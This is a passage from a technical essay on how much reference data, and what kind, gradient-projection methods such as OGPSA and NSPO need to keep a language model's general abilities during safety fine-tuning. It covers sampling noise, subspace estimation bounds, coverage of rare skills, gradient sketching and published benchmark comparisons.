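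If the noise in ĝ is unrelated to the safety gradient, projecting against ĝ removes, on average, a fraction cos² of the safety gradient's component along ḡ, where cos² is the squared cosine between ĝ and ḡ. With 200 samples, projection would remove about half of the interference with the reference task if B is 200, but only 9% if B is 2,000. Rebuilding the subspace every few updates does not average this error away, because each projection uses only the latest estimate.

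The n in the formula may also be smaller than the reference set, because Sun and colleagues use only a mini-batch at each refresh. If that mini-batch had 128 samples, like their training batch, the squared cosine for B = 200 would be 0.39. Using all 200 reference samples would give their exact mean gradient, but they are a random draw from a larger dataset, so the estimate of the domain's mean gradient would still have the sampling error of n = 200.

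The same reasoning extends to an unseen capability. If c is the cosine between the capability's gradient and ḡ, the estimated direction covers a share of about

c²/(1 + B/n)

of the capability's squared gradient. Wei and colleagues use the same expression, before squaring, for biased gradient estimates, and call c the ceiling that larger batches cannot raise. If c² is 0.2, perfect estimation covers 20% of the capability, and 200 samples with a noise scale of 200 cover 10%. More samples can recover the missing 10%, but the other 80% is coverage error.

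A second domain's direction can be harder to estimate than the first. Suppose the first direction is known exactly and the second domain's mean gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with it. Subtracting the shared part leaves 19% of the second mean's squared length but nearly all of its noise, so the noise scale rises about fivefold. The noise also makes the remainder longer, so OGPSA's cut-off for redundant directions may keep a domain that adds almost nothing except noise.

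### Known values of the noise scale

Researchers usually estimate the noise scale from the average squared length of gradients at two batch sizes. In the example with B = 200, a single example's gradient has an expected squared length of 25 + 5,000 = 5,025, and the mean gradient of a batch of 64 has 25 + 5,000/64 ≈ 103. Solving these two equations gives the signal, 25, and the variance, 5,000. But estimating the averages takes a lot of data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used batches of 1 and 64 on checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and averaged over 4,096 batches to get a stable estimate.

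*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest public collection of noise scale measurements. It covers 433 training runs, including 178 of GPT-style models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters trained on web text. At the end of well-tuned runs, the noise scale was between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. Models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, but a poorly chosen learning rate could change it by nearly a factor of ten.

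At 500 tokens per reference sample, 0.5 to 1 million tokens is 1,000 to 2,000 samples, so an average over 200 samples would have a squared cosine of only 0.17 to 0.09. This conversion is rough because web text is much more varied than a set of instructions or factual questions. Examples from a narrow domain should have more similar gradients, which would lower the noise scale.

Some evidence closer to post-training comes from reinforcement learning. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained language models with GRPO, the algorithm NSPO builds on, and sampled eight answers per prompt. Larger batches reached the same result in proportionally fewer updates up to a point, but runs at batch settings of 2,048 and 4,096 departed from this pattern. McCandlish and colleagues found that such a turning point approximates the noise scale to within an order of magnitude,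 although Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale tends to be lower than the turning point in generative tasks.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with GRPO, keeping the number of updates the same for every batch size. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 40.3% with 4 answers per batch to 48.3% with 1,024, and was 48.1% with 4,096, so gradient noise seems to have mattered up to about a thousand answers per batch. However, a gradient based on rewards for sampled answers can be much noisier than one based on fixed target answers.

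None of these measurements covers the supervised and preference losses that OGPSA applies to its reference data. Those losses could have a higher noise scale because the model is already skilled. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises during training as the loss falls, and Wei and colleagues saw it rise sharply in the pendulum task once performance had levelled off and the true gradient had shrunk. If the mean gradient halves while the variance stays the same, the noise scale B quadruples.

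DPO may be less affected at the start of training. Its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, and while the two are identical, every pair of answers has the same weight in the gradient, however well the model already does the task. The noise scale could still be large, because the gradients of different pairs can point in different directions.

A developer can check this with little compute by splitting the reference samples into two halves and comparing their average gradients. The expected cosine between two independent averages of n samples is about 1/(1 + B/n). If two halves of 100 samples have a cosine of 0.5, B is about 100, and the average over all 200 samples would have a squared cosine of about 0.67 with the true gradient. A cosine near zero between the halves would mean that OGPSA is protecting mostly noise.

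### Estimating a subspace of layer inputs

For NSPO, let x be a token's input vector at a given layer. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over all tokens the reference domains could supply, and let Ĉ be the same average over the sampled tokens. The eigenvectors of Ĉ approximate those of C, and we need to know how closely.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, which the mathematicians Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved in 1970, gives a bound. If θ is the largest principal angle between the true and the estimated protected subspace, then up to a constant factor

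sin θ ≤ ‖Ĉ − C‖/δ

Here δ is the eigenvalue gap, the difference between the smallest eigenvalue that belongs to the protected subspace and the largest that does not. The bound depends on this gap because a small error can rotate eigenvectors a lot when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. Suppose C has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 along two perpendicular axes, and sampling adds an error of 0.1 to the two off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector rotates by about 11 degrees. The sine of that angle is 0.19, just within the bound of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.99, the same error rotates the eigenvector by 44 degrees.

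The size of the error depends on the effective rank, r = tr(C)/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. A matrix with the eigenvalues 10, 5 and 5 has an effective rank of 2, although it has three dimensions. For n independent inputs without extreme outliers, and n larger than r, the error is typically about

‖Ĉ − C‖ ≈ λ₁√(r/n)

again leaving out a constant. The layer's width, which is several thousand, does not appear in this formula. If a few directions account for most of the inputs, a moderate sample can estimate the matrix well even in a very wide layer.

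Combining the two results gives the number of samples for a target sine s:

n ≈ r/(ρ²s²)

where ρ = δ/λ₁ is the gap relative to the largest eigenvalue. With an effective rank of 50, a relative gap of 0.5 and a target sine of 0.2, this is 50/(0.25 × 0.04) = 5,000 independent samples. These values are only illustrative, and the omitted constants could raise the number several times.

The relative gap affects the sample count more than the effective rank does because the formula squares it. NSPO's threshold lies far down the list of eigenvalues, where neighbouring values are probably very close together. With a relative gap of 0.01, the formula gives 12.5 million samples.

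A low effective rank can also be misleading. Niu and colleagues do not subtract the mean input before computing their matrix, so a large mean can dominate the first eigenvalue. If this made λ₁ ten times larger in the example and left the other eigenvalues unchanged, the effective rank would fall from 50 to 5.9, but the relative gap would fall to 0.05 and the required number of samples would rise to 59,000.

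### Capturing the energy without identifying the directions

NSPO needs the reference inputs to have little energy (average squared length) along the free directions. It does not need to identify each direction correctly, because confusing two directions with nearly equal eigenvalues barely changes the energy along them. In the example with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.99, the estimated eigenvector is 44 degrees off but still captures 0.995 units of energy, compared with 1 for the correct one.

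NSPO's threshold gives a simple guarantee that does not involve the gap. Suppose NSPO averages over tokens and uses a threshold τ. For every vector v of length 1 in the estimated free space, the sample energy vᵀĈv is at most τ. The true energy can exceed it only by the estimation error:

vᵀCv ≤ τ + ‖Ĉ − C‖

With 1,000 independent samples and an effective rank of 50, the error is about 0.22λ₁, so no unprotected direction can have much more than a fifth of the strongest direction's energy. With 5,000 samples, the limit falls to about a tenth. NSPO is therefore unlikely to miss a dominant direction in ordinary text, even with a modest sample.

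This guarantee is weaker for directions that matter only occasionally. The error bound of 0.22λ₁ exceeds the threshold of 0.0005 unless λ₁ is very small. For inputs that vary smoothly, the actual error along a weak direction is usually much smaller than the bound, because it shrinks with the energy along that direction. But the theory excludes outliers such as a direction that one text in a thousand uses strongly and no other text uses at all, which has zero energy in the sample until the sample includes such a text.

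### Texts and tokens

If NSPO's 1,000 reference samples average 200 tokens each, they supply 200,000 input vectors, compared with 5,000 in the example. These vectors provide less information than their number suggests, because the tokens of one text share its language, subject and format, and a transformer computes each token's vector partly from the tokens before it. For example, a second equation in the same maths problem adds much less information than an equation from a different problem.

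Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household. If m tokens come from each text and the average correlation between tokens of the same text is κ, then N tokens are worth about

N/(1 + (m − 1)κ)

independent ones. With 200 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.1, the 200,000 tokens are worth about 9,600. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 2,000. Longer texts bring little improvement: at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand texts are never worth more than 10,000 independent tokens, however long they are. The correlation also differs between directions. It should be low for directions that encode common grammar and high for those that encode a subject or a language.

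Independence also matters when averaging gradients. McCandlish and colleagues point out that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to batch size only when the examples are independent. Wei and colleagues, whose method compares several answers to the same prompt, count each group of answers as one independent unit. They also tested PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that does not need such groups, while keeping the total number of answers fixed. In every setting, using more prompts with fewer answers each gave a gradient estimate that was about as good or better. For a fixed number of tokens, many short and different texts are therefore likely to be better reference data than a few long ones.

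### The chance of missing a rare skill

If a skill appears in a fraction p of the examples in a reference source, the probability that n random samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a skill in 0.1% of examples, this is 82% with 200 samples and 37% with 1,000. A 95% chance of seeing a skill at least once takes about 3/p samples, which is 3,000 for this skill and 300,000 for one that appears in 1 of every 100,000 examples.

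Covering many rare skills takes more samples. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each in 0.1% of examples. A sample of 200 misses 819 of them on average, a sample of 1,000 misses 368, and a sample of 3,000 misses 50. A 95% chance of seeing all 1,000 takes about 9,900 samples. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a long list of equally rare skills is less of a problem than a few extremely rare ones.

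| Random samples | Chance of missing one skill | Expected number missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 819 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 9,900 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

These figures refer to how often a skill appears in the reference source, which can be very different from how often people use that skill. No GSM8K problem, for example, requires reading Old Norse.

A developer who does not know how often each skill occurs can still estimate how much a sample misses. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the probability that the next draw will be a new type is approximately the share of the sample made up of types that occur exactly once. Suppose each example exercises one of the 1,000 skills. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, about 368 skills appear once, so the estimated probability that the next example needs an unseen skill is 37%, which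 matches the calculation. To apply this to reference data, someone must label each example by skill, and the estimate depends on how finely they divide the skills.

### Why a sampled skill can remain unprotected

Even when a rare skill appears in the reference data, its influence on the protected directions may be very small. OGPSA dilutes it by averaging. Suppose that one of 200 samples exercises the skill and that its gradient is perpendicular to the other 199. In the example with B = 200, this gradient has a squared length of about 5,025, while the average over the whole sample has a squared length of about 50. The average contains the skill's gradient with a weight of 1/200, so the estimated direction covers

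5,025/(200² × 50) ≈ 0.25%

of the skill's squared gradient. Under the same assumptions, the share cannot exceed 1/n, or 0.5%, for any noise scale. The skill is in the reference set but gets almost no protection from being there.

NSPO keeps separate directions, so it can protect a rare one, but only if its eigenvalue exceeds the threshold. Suppose that a skill uses an input direction that no other text uses, and that each token of a text with this skill has a squared length of 0.3 along it. If all texts are equally long and NSPO averages over tokens, the eigenvalue for this direction is 0.3 times the fraction of texts with the skill. With one such text among 1,000, the eigenvalue is 0.0003, which is below the threshold of 0.0005, so NSPO does not protect the direction from safety updates.

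A larger random sample does not fix this, because the average energy along the direction approaches its true value, 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, which is below the threshold. In a sample of 200, one text makes up 0.5% of the sample, which is enough to exceed the threshold, and the chance of drawing at least one is 18%. In a sample of 1,000, it takes two texts, and the chance is 26%. In a sample of 10,000, it takes 17 texts, but the expected number is 10, so the chance falls to about 3% and the method almost always drops the direction.

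This result depends on dividing the matrix by the number of tokens, but Niu and colleagues write KKᵀ as a plain sum. With a plain sum, a text of 200 tokens would add 200 × 0.3 = 60 to the eigenvalue, far above the threshold, so one appearance would be enough for protection. But a plain sum over 200,000 tokens would also protect any direction with an average energy above 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per token. Unless the inputs are extremely small, that would leave almost no null space for safety training, and NSPO's large safety gains suggest that plenty remained. An average or some other scaling therefore seems more likely.

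One possible remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.0002, which would protect the direction in the example in any large sample. But this would also protect every other direction with an energy between 0.0002 and 0.0005, including many that no skill needs, and so remove more of the safety gradient.

Losing one direction need not destroy the whole skill, because NSPO still protects the directions the skill shares with common tasks.

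### Sampling each domain separately

Stratified sampling divides the source into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of samples from each. For reference data, the natural strata are domains. Sampling this way makes a rare skill more likely to appear and gives it more weight when it does.

Suppose that a domain makes up 1% of a general source and that 10% of its examples use a particular skill, so the skill appears in 0.1% of all examples. A random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including it. If the developer instead divides the source into 20 domains and draws 50 examples from each, the total is still 1,000, but the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Sampling only the relevant domain would take 29 examples for a 95% chance, compared with about 3,000 from the general source.

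The skill's expected share of the reference data also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the example for NSPO, this raises the eigenvalue of the skill's special direction from 0.0003 to 0.0015, three times the threshold, so the stratified sample protects the direction. A random sample of 10,000 texts is ten times larger but leaves the expected eigenvalue at 0.0003, below the threshold, so it usually does not protect the direction.

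A developer could also apply the threshold to each domain separately and protect every direction that passes in at least one. The skill makes up 10% of its own domain, so its eigenvalue there would be about 0.03, and adding more domains would not dilute it. Niu and colleagues use a simpler method, computing one matrix per layer from their mixed sample.

OGPSA already separates its domains, which is especially important because it averages gradients. Pooling UltraFeedback and HaluEval would produce a single mean gradient, and parts on which the two domains disagree could cancel. Separate averages give two directions whose span always contains the pooled mean. A rare skill within UltraFeedback would still be diluted, though, because its gradients are averaged with the rest of that domain's. To avoid this, the skill would need its own reference set, which would require one more gradient at each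 refresh and add one more direction that safety training cannot use.

Stratification works only for domains that someone has thought to list. A skill spread thinly over all the listed domains, such as noticing a false assumption in a question, is as rare in a stratified sample as in a random one. To cover such skills, the developer has to search for examples directly or draw the much larger sample that random sampling requires.

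## What sketching can and cannot save

Protecting rare skills requires many separate gradient directions rather than one average per domain, and methods that use gradients of the whole model quickly run out of memory to store them. A sketch is a much smaller matrix that approximately preserves the geometry of a large one. It lets a method use thousands of reference gradients when it has room for only a few hundred vectors or fewer.

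### Why gradients need compression

*Select or Project?* (2026), a study of tracing a model's outputs to its training data, puts the gradient of one sample at about 4.7 GB for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, one gradient is about 15 GB at two bytes per entry. OGPSA's two directions therefore take 30 GB. One direction for each of its 400 reference samples would take 6 TB, and 10,000 directions would take 150 TB. *FOGO* (2026), which presents an optimizer for continual learning, calls both the storage and the per-step projection prohibitive for large models.

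Memory is less of a problem for NSPO, which stores one d by d matrix per layer however many samples it uses. For a layer with 4,000 inputs, the matrix has 16 million entries and takes 64 MB at four bytes per entry. *Beyond Retention* (2026) calls such matrices infeasible for foundation models and estimates the subspace from a small set of samples within LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only small added matrices. But Niu and colleagues computed the full matrices for models with seven and eight billion parameters, so the computation is feasible at least at that size.

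Let A be the matrix of reference gradients, with one row per sample and one column per parameter. A developer can make A smaller by shortening the rows or by keeping fewer of them.

### Subspace embeddings

To shorten the rows, multiply each gradient g by a random matrix S, which turns billions of entries into m numbers. S is a subspace embedding for a given subspace if every vector x in that subspace satisfies

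(1 − ε)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Sx‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖²

With ε = 0.1, every squared length stays within 10% of its true value. Inner products also change little, so a developer can use the short versions to estimate the angles between gradients, and from those the uncovered shares.

*Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014) proves that a suitably scaled matrix of random normal numbers is a subspace embedding for a k-dimensional space with probability 1 − δ, provided that m is of order

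(k + log(1/δ))/ε²

This formula does not depend on the number of parameters. For 50 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 5,500 numbers per gradient, before multiplying by a constant factor.

The proof starts from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random matrix preserves the lengths and inner products of f fixed vectors if m is of order log(f/δ)/ε². A k-dimensional subspace contains infinitely many vectors, but a set of 9ᵏ of them can include one within distance 1/2 of every unit vector in the subspace. Any other unit vector is a sum of scaled copies of these, whose lengths halve at each term, so S preserves it too. The logarithm of 9ᵏ is about 2.2k, so m grows in proportion to k. *Lower Bounds for Oblivious Subspace Embeddings* (Nelson and Nguyễn, 2013) proved that m cannot be of smaller order for any random matrix chosen without looking at the data.

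The matrix S can itself be too large to store. *Select or Project?* estimates that a single projection matrix for its 1.2-billion-parameter model would take petabytes, so it projects 113 parts of the gradient separately. Another solution is to fill S mostly with zeros. *Optimal Subspace Embeddings* (Chenakkod, Dereziński and Dong, 2025) proves that about log(k)/ε non-zero entries per column are enough when m is close to the smallest possible value. In the example with 50 dimensions, that is roughly 40 non-zero entries per column instead of 5,500.

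*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) goes further by keeping only one bit per projected coordinate. This reduces a gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 GB to about 115.6 KB, so 400 reference gradients would take 46 MB instead of 25 TB.

Shortened gradients can supply the weights for the projection, although they cannot themselves be subtracted from a full-length safety gradient. Projection subtracts the weighted sum of reference gradients, Σcᵢgᵢ, that is closest to the safety gradient. A developer can find nearly the same weights by solving this least-squares problem with the shortened gradients. If the sketch S is an embedding with ε = 0.1 for the span of the reference gradients and the safety gradient, the error left in the protected subspace is at most about 11% as long as the part that projection should keep.

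The full-length sum is then the gradient of the reference losses weighted by cᵢ, and computing it takes one more pass over the reference samples. The embedding saves memory, but with 400 reference samples and a safety batch of 128, this extra pass makes each update take about four times as much computation.

### Frequent Directions

Frequent Directions keeps fewer rows but leaves them at full length. Liberty (2012), in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching*, adapted the method from an algorithm for finding the most common items in a long stream with only a few counters. That algorithm gives each new item a free counter. When no counter is free, it reduces all of them by the same amount until one reaches zero and can be reused. These reductions remove rare items and leave the common ones.

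Frequent Directions does the same with directions. It keeps a sketch B with ℓ rows, of which the last is empty, and processes the gradients one at a time:

1. Put the next gradient in the empty row.
2. Use singular value decomposition to replace the rows with perpendicular ones that have the same total energy along every direction, sorted from longest to shortest.
3. Subtract the squared length of the last row from the squared length of every row. The last row is now zero and can take the next gradient.

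Suppose the sketch has two rows and the gradients are (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0). After the second gradient, the squared lengths are 9 and 4, and subtracting 4 from each leaves 5 and 0. After the third, they are 5 and 4, and subtracting 4 again leaves 1 and 0. The final sketch contains only (1, 0, 0). The second direction has disappeared, although its total energy of 8 was close to the first direction's 9.

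Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, proved a limit on this loss. For every direction x of length 1 and every k smaller than ℓ,

0 ≤ ‖Ax‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ ‖A − A_k‖²_F/(ℓ − k)

Here ‖Ax‖² is the energy along x, summed over all the gradients instead of averaged. A_k is the best approximation of A using only k directions, so the numerator is the energy outside the top k directions. In the small example with k = 1, the limit is 8/(2 − 1) = 8, which is the energy each direction lost.

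The proof compares the loss in one direction with the total loss. Each subtraction removes an amount s from each of ℓ perpendicular rows, so the total energy falls by ℓs while no single direction loses more than s. If the subtractions add up to Δ, the total loss is ℓΔ. The top k directions account for at most kΔ of this, so at least (ℓ − k)Δ must come from the energy outside them. The loss in any one direction is therefore at most that outside energy divided by ℓ − k.

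Now take 10,000 gradients of length 1, with 90% of their energy in the top 50 directions, and a sketch with 150 rows. The total energy is 10,000, of which 1,000 lies outside the top 50 directions. The limit is

1,000/(150 − 50) = 10

A direction shared by fewer than about 10 gradients may therefore vanish from the sketch, even though the skill behind it was in the reference data. If only half of each gradient's squared length lies along that direction, the threshold rises to about 20. These are worst cases, and a direction below the threshold can survive. If it does, projection protects it fully, because projection depends only on the directions of the sketch's rows, not their lengths.

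A direction carried by a single gradient is guaranteed to survive only if the limit is below 1, which takes more than 1,050 rows. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would need about 16 TB, compared with 2.3 TB for 150 rows. A better algorithm would not help much, since Ghashami and colleagues also proved that any method with the same guarantee needs memory of the same order. A subspace embedding does preserve single-gradient directions, but its m grows with the number of independent gradients.

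Sketching each domain separately takes fewer resources. Suppose one domain supplies 100 of the 10,000 gradients, and five of these carry a direction no other gradient uses. A joint sketch may lose that direction. If 90% of the domain's energy lies in its top 10 directions, a separate sketch with 30 rows loses at most 10/(30 − 10) = 0.5 units of energy in any direction, so the rare direction keeps at least 4.5 of its 5 units. Ghashami and colleagues show how to merge sketches by stacking them and shrinking the result, which helps when several machines share the work. For rare skills, stacking the domain sketches without shrinking them again is safer.

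A sketch can capture nearly all the gradient energy and still lose rare directions. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), a sketch with twice as many rows as protected directions captured 99.966% of the energy, compared with 99.972% for the full covariance matrix. For 10,000 gradients of length 1, the missing 0.034% would be 3.4 units, enough to include all the energy from three skills that appear once each. The full matrix would miss 2.8 units, so most of the loss comes from keeping only the strongest directions, and sketching adds 0.6 units.

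### Tests with stored gradients

The closest experiment to a sketched version of OGPSA uses small image networks. *SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients for Farajtabar and colleagues' original projection method. In its simplest version, each new gradient is added to every stored vector after being multiplied by a different random number for each vector. The table gives the final accuracy on three sequences of handwritten-digit tasks for a network with 113,610 parameters.

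| Protection | Rotated digits | Shuffled pixels | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 73.4% | 60.4% |
| 1,200 gradients chosen at random | 84.7% | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| 4,800 gradients sketched to 1,200 vectors | 86.3% | 83.0% | 68.4% |
| All 4,800 gradients | 88.8% | 83.8% | 71.4% |

Sketching did better than discarding three quarters of the gradients, but it did not match full storage. When Min and colleagues sketched 100,000 gradients of the rotated digits to the same 1,200 vectors, accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 86.5%. A version that gives more weight to strong directions gained more, from 86.0% to 87.6%. Min and colleagues sum a sketch's error over all stored gradients because this gives more weight to directions that appear often, which makes it a poor measure for protecting rare skills.

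Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, supplies the theory for a related method. The Jacobian J of a task has one row per example, the gradient of the model's output on that example. Heckel multiplies J by a random matrix S with s rows, so that n examples become s random mixtures. While the model learns the next task, the loss includes the penalty

½‖SJ(θ − θ_A)‖²

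where θ_A holds the parameters after the first task. The penalty is a soft constraint against changes that would alter the old outputs.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, the penalty with the full Jacobian gives exactly the same result as training on both tasks together. Heckel proves that with a sketch the parameters differ from that result by an amount that shrinks as 1/√s. The necessary s depends on the effective rank of the Jacobian, not on the number of parameters. For two linear regression tasks with d inputs and n examples each, the error is of order

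√(d/n) + √(d/s)

With 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and a sketch of 400 rows, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.5. A million examples would reduce the first term to 0.01 but leave the second at 0.5, so past a certain point more reference data help little without a larger sketch.

A second theorem covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where they behave almost linearly in their parameters. The sketch again adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√s. Language models have finite width and many layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

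Heckel tested sketch sizes of 100 and 400 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. On ten tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, a network with about 400,000 parameters performed nearly as well with a sketch of 100 as when trained on all the data. So did the same network with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to each parameter separately. In a harder test, with a smaller model that learned only weights on 4,704 fixed random features, a sketch of 400 nearly matched training on all the data, while EWC did much worse. On pairs of digits learned in sequence, a sketch of 100 was almost as good as training on all the data, and EWC failed.

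The gap between sketching and training on all the data widened from task to task, because each task's sketch adds its own error. OGPSA would avoid some of this build-up by making a new sketch at each refresh, but the errors would still accumulate if a developer carried one set of sketches through SFT, DPO and later updates.

### Sketching throughout training

*Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses Frequent Directions on a larger model, a vision transformer that learns groups of image classes in sequence. For each trained layer, the paper's method, CoSO, reduces each gradient matrix computed during a task to its strongest directions and merges them into a sketch of 100 to 160 vectors. The sketch approximates the sum of the gradients' covariance matrices over the task. CoSO then protects the leading directions that hold 98% of the sketch's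 energy by projecting all later updates away from them.

On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 kinds of object, CoSO reached 78.19% accuracy after 20 tasks, compared with 75.42% for the next best method. In the 10-task version, it used 13.61 GB of memory, while the other methods used between 11.54 and 15.62 GB. In a separate comparison on 20 tasks, the full method scored 78.27%, compared with 69.75% without projection and 76.68% with projection that used only the gradient directions from the end of each task.

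Gradients from all of training were therefore better reference data than a single late snapshot. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the sketch with an exact covariance matrix, so the loss from the approximation is unknown. Their error bound is also too low when the weak eigenvalues are below 1, because it sums the squares of those eigenvalues, while the theorem of Ghashami and colleagues sums the eigenvalues themselves. The accuracy figures do not measure protection of unseen capabilities, because CoSO had sketched gradients from every earlier class in the test.

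### Coverage after sketching

Every row of a Frequent Directions sketch and every vector that Min and colleagues store is a weighted sum of reference gradients. The sketched subspace therefore lies inside the span of the original gradients, so the uncovered share of a capability can only stay the same or rise with sketching. The lower limit of zero in Ghashami and colleagues' theorem also implies that a direction with no energy in the reference data has none in the sketch.

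A subspace embedding can make coverage look better than it is. With ε = 0.1, a capability whose gradient is perpendicular to every reference gradient has no protection, but measurement error can make the cosine between its gradient and a reference gradient appear as high as 0.1.

Sketching can still improve on OGPSA for skills in the reference data, because OGPSA loses them when it averages the gradients. In the example with 10,000 gradients, suppose 180 point in each of the top 50 directions, 20 point in one further direction, and the other 980 each have their own direction. If all these directions are perpendicular, the average covers only about 0.025% of the direction with 20 gradients. The sketch with 150 rows has a limit of 10, so it keeps at least half of that direction's energy, and projection can protect the direction completely.

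Sun and colleagues list OGPSA's reliance on diverse reference data as one of its limits, and sketching does not remove it. Adding rows to the sketch for the same samples can at best match the protection that full storage would give.

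## Safety-training experiments that vary the reference data

Sun et al. and Niu et al. both varied the reference data. OGPSA scored nearly the same on common benchmarks with 50 to 100 samples per domain as with 200. The effect of the domain is less clear, because NSPO did about equally well with code, maths or general text, while OGPSA did much better with some sources than with others. In one OGPSA test, a reference set of only maths problems protected the model's ability to answer factual questions.

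### Models, benchmarks and noise

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. They measured general ability with six benchmarks: SimpleQA, MMLU, IFEval, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), HHH (choices between a better and a worse answer) and AdvGLUE (language tasks reworded to mislead the model). They used four more to measure how well the models resist or refuse harmful requests. The experiments that vary the reference data all use the Qwen model, and most have reported results for only six of the ten benchmarks.

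Each setting has one score and no error bars, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of the noise. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so a score near 3% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The MMLU scores are all consistent with a subset of 1,400 questions, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 points. Variation between training runs adds more noise, of unknown size.

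Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct and tested them on seven safety benchmarks and seven general ones. The general benchmarks cover knowledge (MMLU and SuperGPQA), instruction following (AlpacaEval), maths (GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They describe the error figures in their main results as standard deviations over three independent runs, but nearly all those for GSM8K equal the standard error expected from its 1,319 test questions. For the original Qwen model, for example, both are 1.07 points. The GSM8K error figures therefore probably reflect the number of questions, not the variation between training runs. The experiments that vary the reference data have no error figures.

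### Comparison with replay and Gradient Projection Memory

The table shows how the Qwen model performed after SFT with several remedies for the alignment tax. StrongReject measures safety, and the other columns measure general ability. Weight averaging means averaging the parameters from before and after safety training.

| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | GPQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
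| Before safety training | 44.83 | 3.33 | 34.18 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
| SFT alone | 90.48 | 0.79 | 34.18 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| SFT with replay | 70.38 | 3.47 | 23.57 | 53.42 | 75.35 |
| SFT with weight averaging | 66.65 | 2.24 | 34.04 | 61.74 | 73.82 |
| SFT with GPM | 86.66 | 1.06 | 33.17 | 61.92 | 68.81 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.37 | 3.61 | 34.68 | 63.03 | 69.72 |

Replay used 10,000 UltraFeedback samples, 25 times as many as OGPSA's reference data. It restored the SimpleQA score but made the model less safe, and the IFEval score fell further than after SFT alone. The GPQA score fell to about the level of random guessing. Replay processed 25.2 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for OGPSA and 4.0 million for SFT alone. On the Llama model after SFT and DPO, replay scored slightly higher than OGPSA on IFEval (59.15 against 57.67) and SimpleQA (4.05 against 3.28), but lower on StrongReject (75.73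 against 94.48).

GPM recovered about two thirds of the loss on IFEval but only a tenth of the loss on SimpleQA. GPM protects far more directions than OGPSA, but that was not enough to preserve factual answers in this test. The comparison covers only one GPM setting, though, and GPM's results depend on how much of the input energy it protects.

OGPSA was less effective on the Llama model after SFT, where it recovered 3.1 of the 10.2 points lost on IFEval. After DPO, it recovered 22.6 of 26.1 points. The results for smaller Qwen models after SFT resembled those at 7 billion parameters. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 54.71 to 51.39 without projection and to 53.97 with it.

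Sun and colleagues also report an average gain of 39% across all ten benchmarks for OGPSA after SFT on Qwen. This is an average of relative changes, so benchmarks with low starting scores dominate it. The refusal rate on WildChat, a set of toxic requests from real users, rose from 16.0% to 57.6%, which alone contributes 26 of the 39 points. The average is therefore a poor measure of retained ability.

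The clearest example of projection failing to protect an ability is on AdvGLUE, which tests models on deliberately misleading text. SFT lowered the Qwen model's score by 8.1 points, and OGPSA recovered only 0.2 of them. Replay recovered 5.9, so most of the loss was avoidable. Neither UltraFeedback nor HaluEval consists of deliberately misleading text, which suggests that the reference data didn't cover this ability. But after SFT and DPO, OGPSA recovered about half of the AdvGLUE loss on Qwen, and after DPO on Llama it raised the score from 33.17 to 49.59, above the original 46.30. Whether the same reference data protects an ability can therefore depend on the model or training stage.

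NSPO's strongest competitor on general ability was BFPO, a method that trains on safety and helpfulness preferences together. On Qwen, BFPO scored 83.85 on GSM8K and 95.22 on AlpacaEval, compared with 81.96 and 94.33 for NSPO. Training on general data can therefore preserve ability as well as projection does. But NSPO was safer, giving harmful answers to 0.50% of HarmBench requests, compared with 11.33% for BFPO.

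### The number of reference samples in OGPSA

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA with 50, 100, 150 and 200 samples from each of its two domains.

| Samples per domain | SimpleQA after DPO | IFEval after DPO | SimpleQA after SFT | IFEval after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| 50 | 3.37 | 61.18 | 3.35 | 61.74 |
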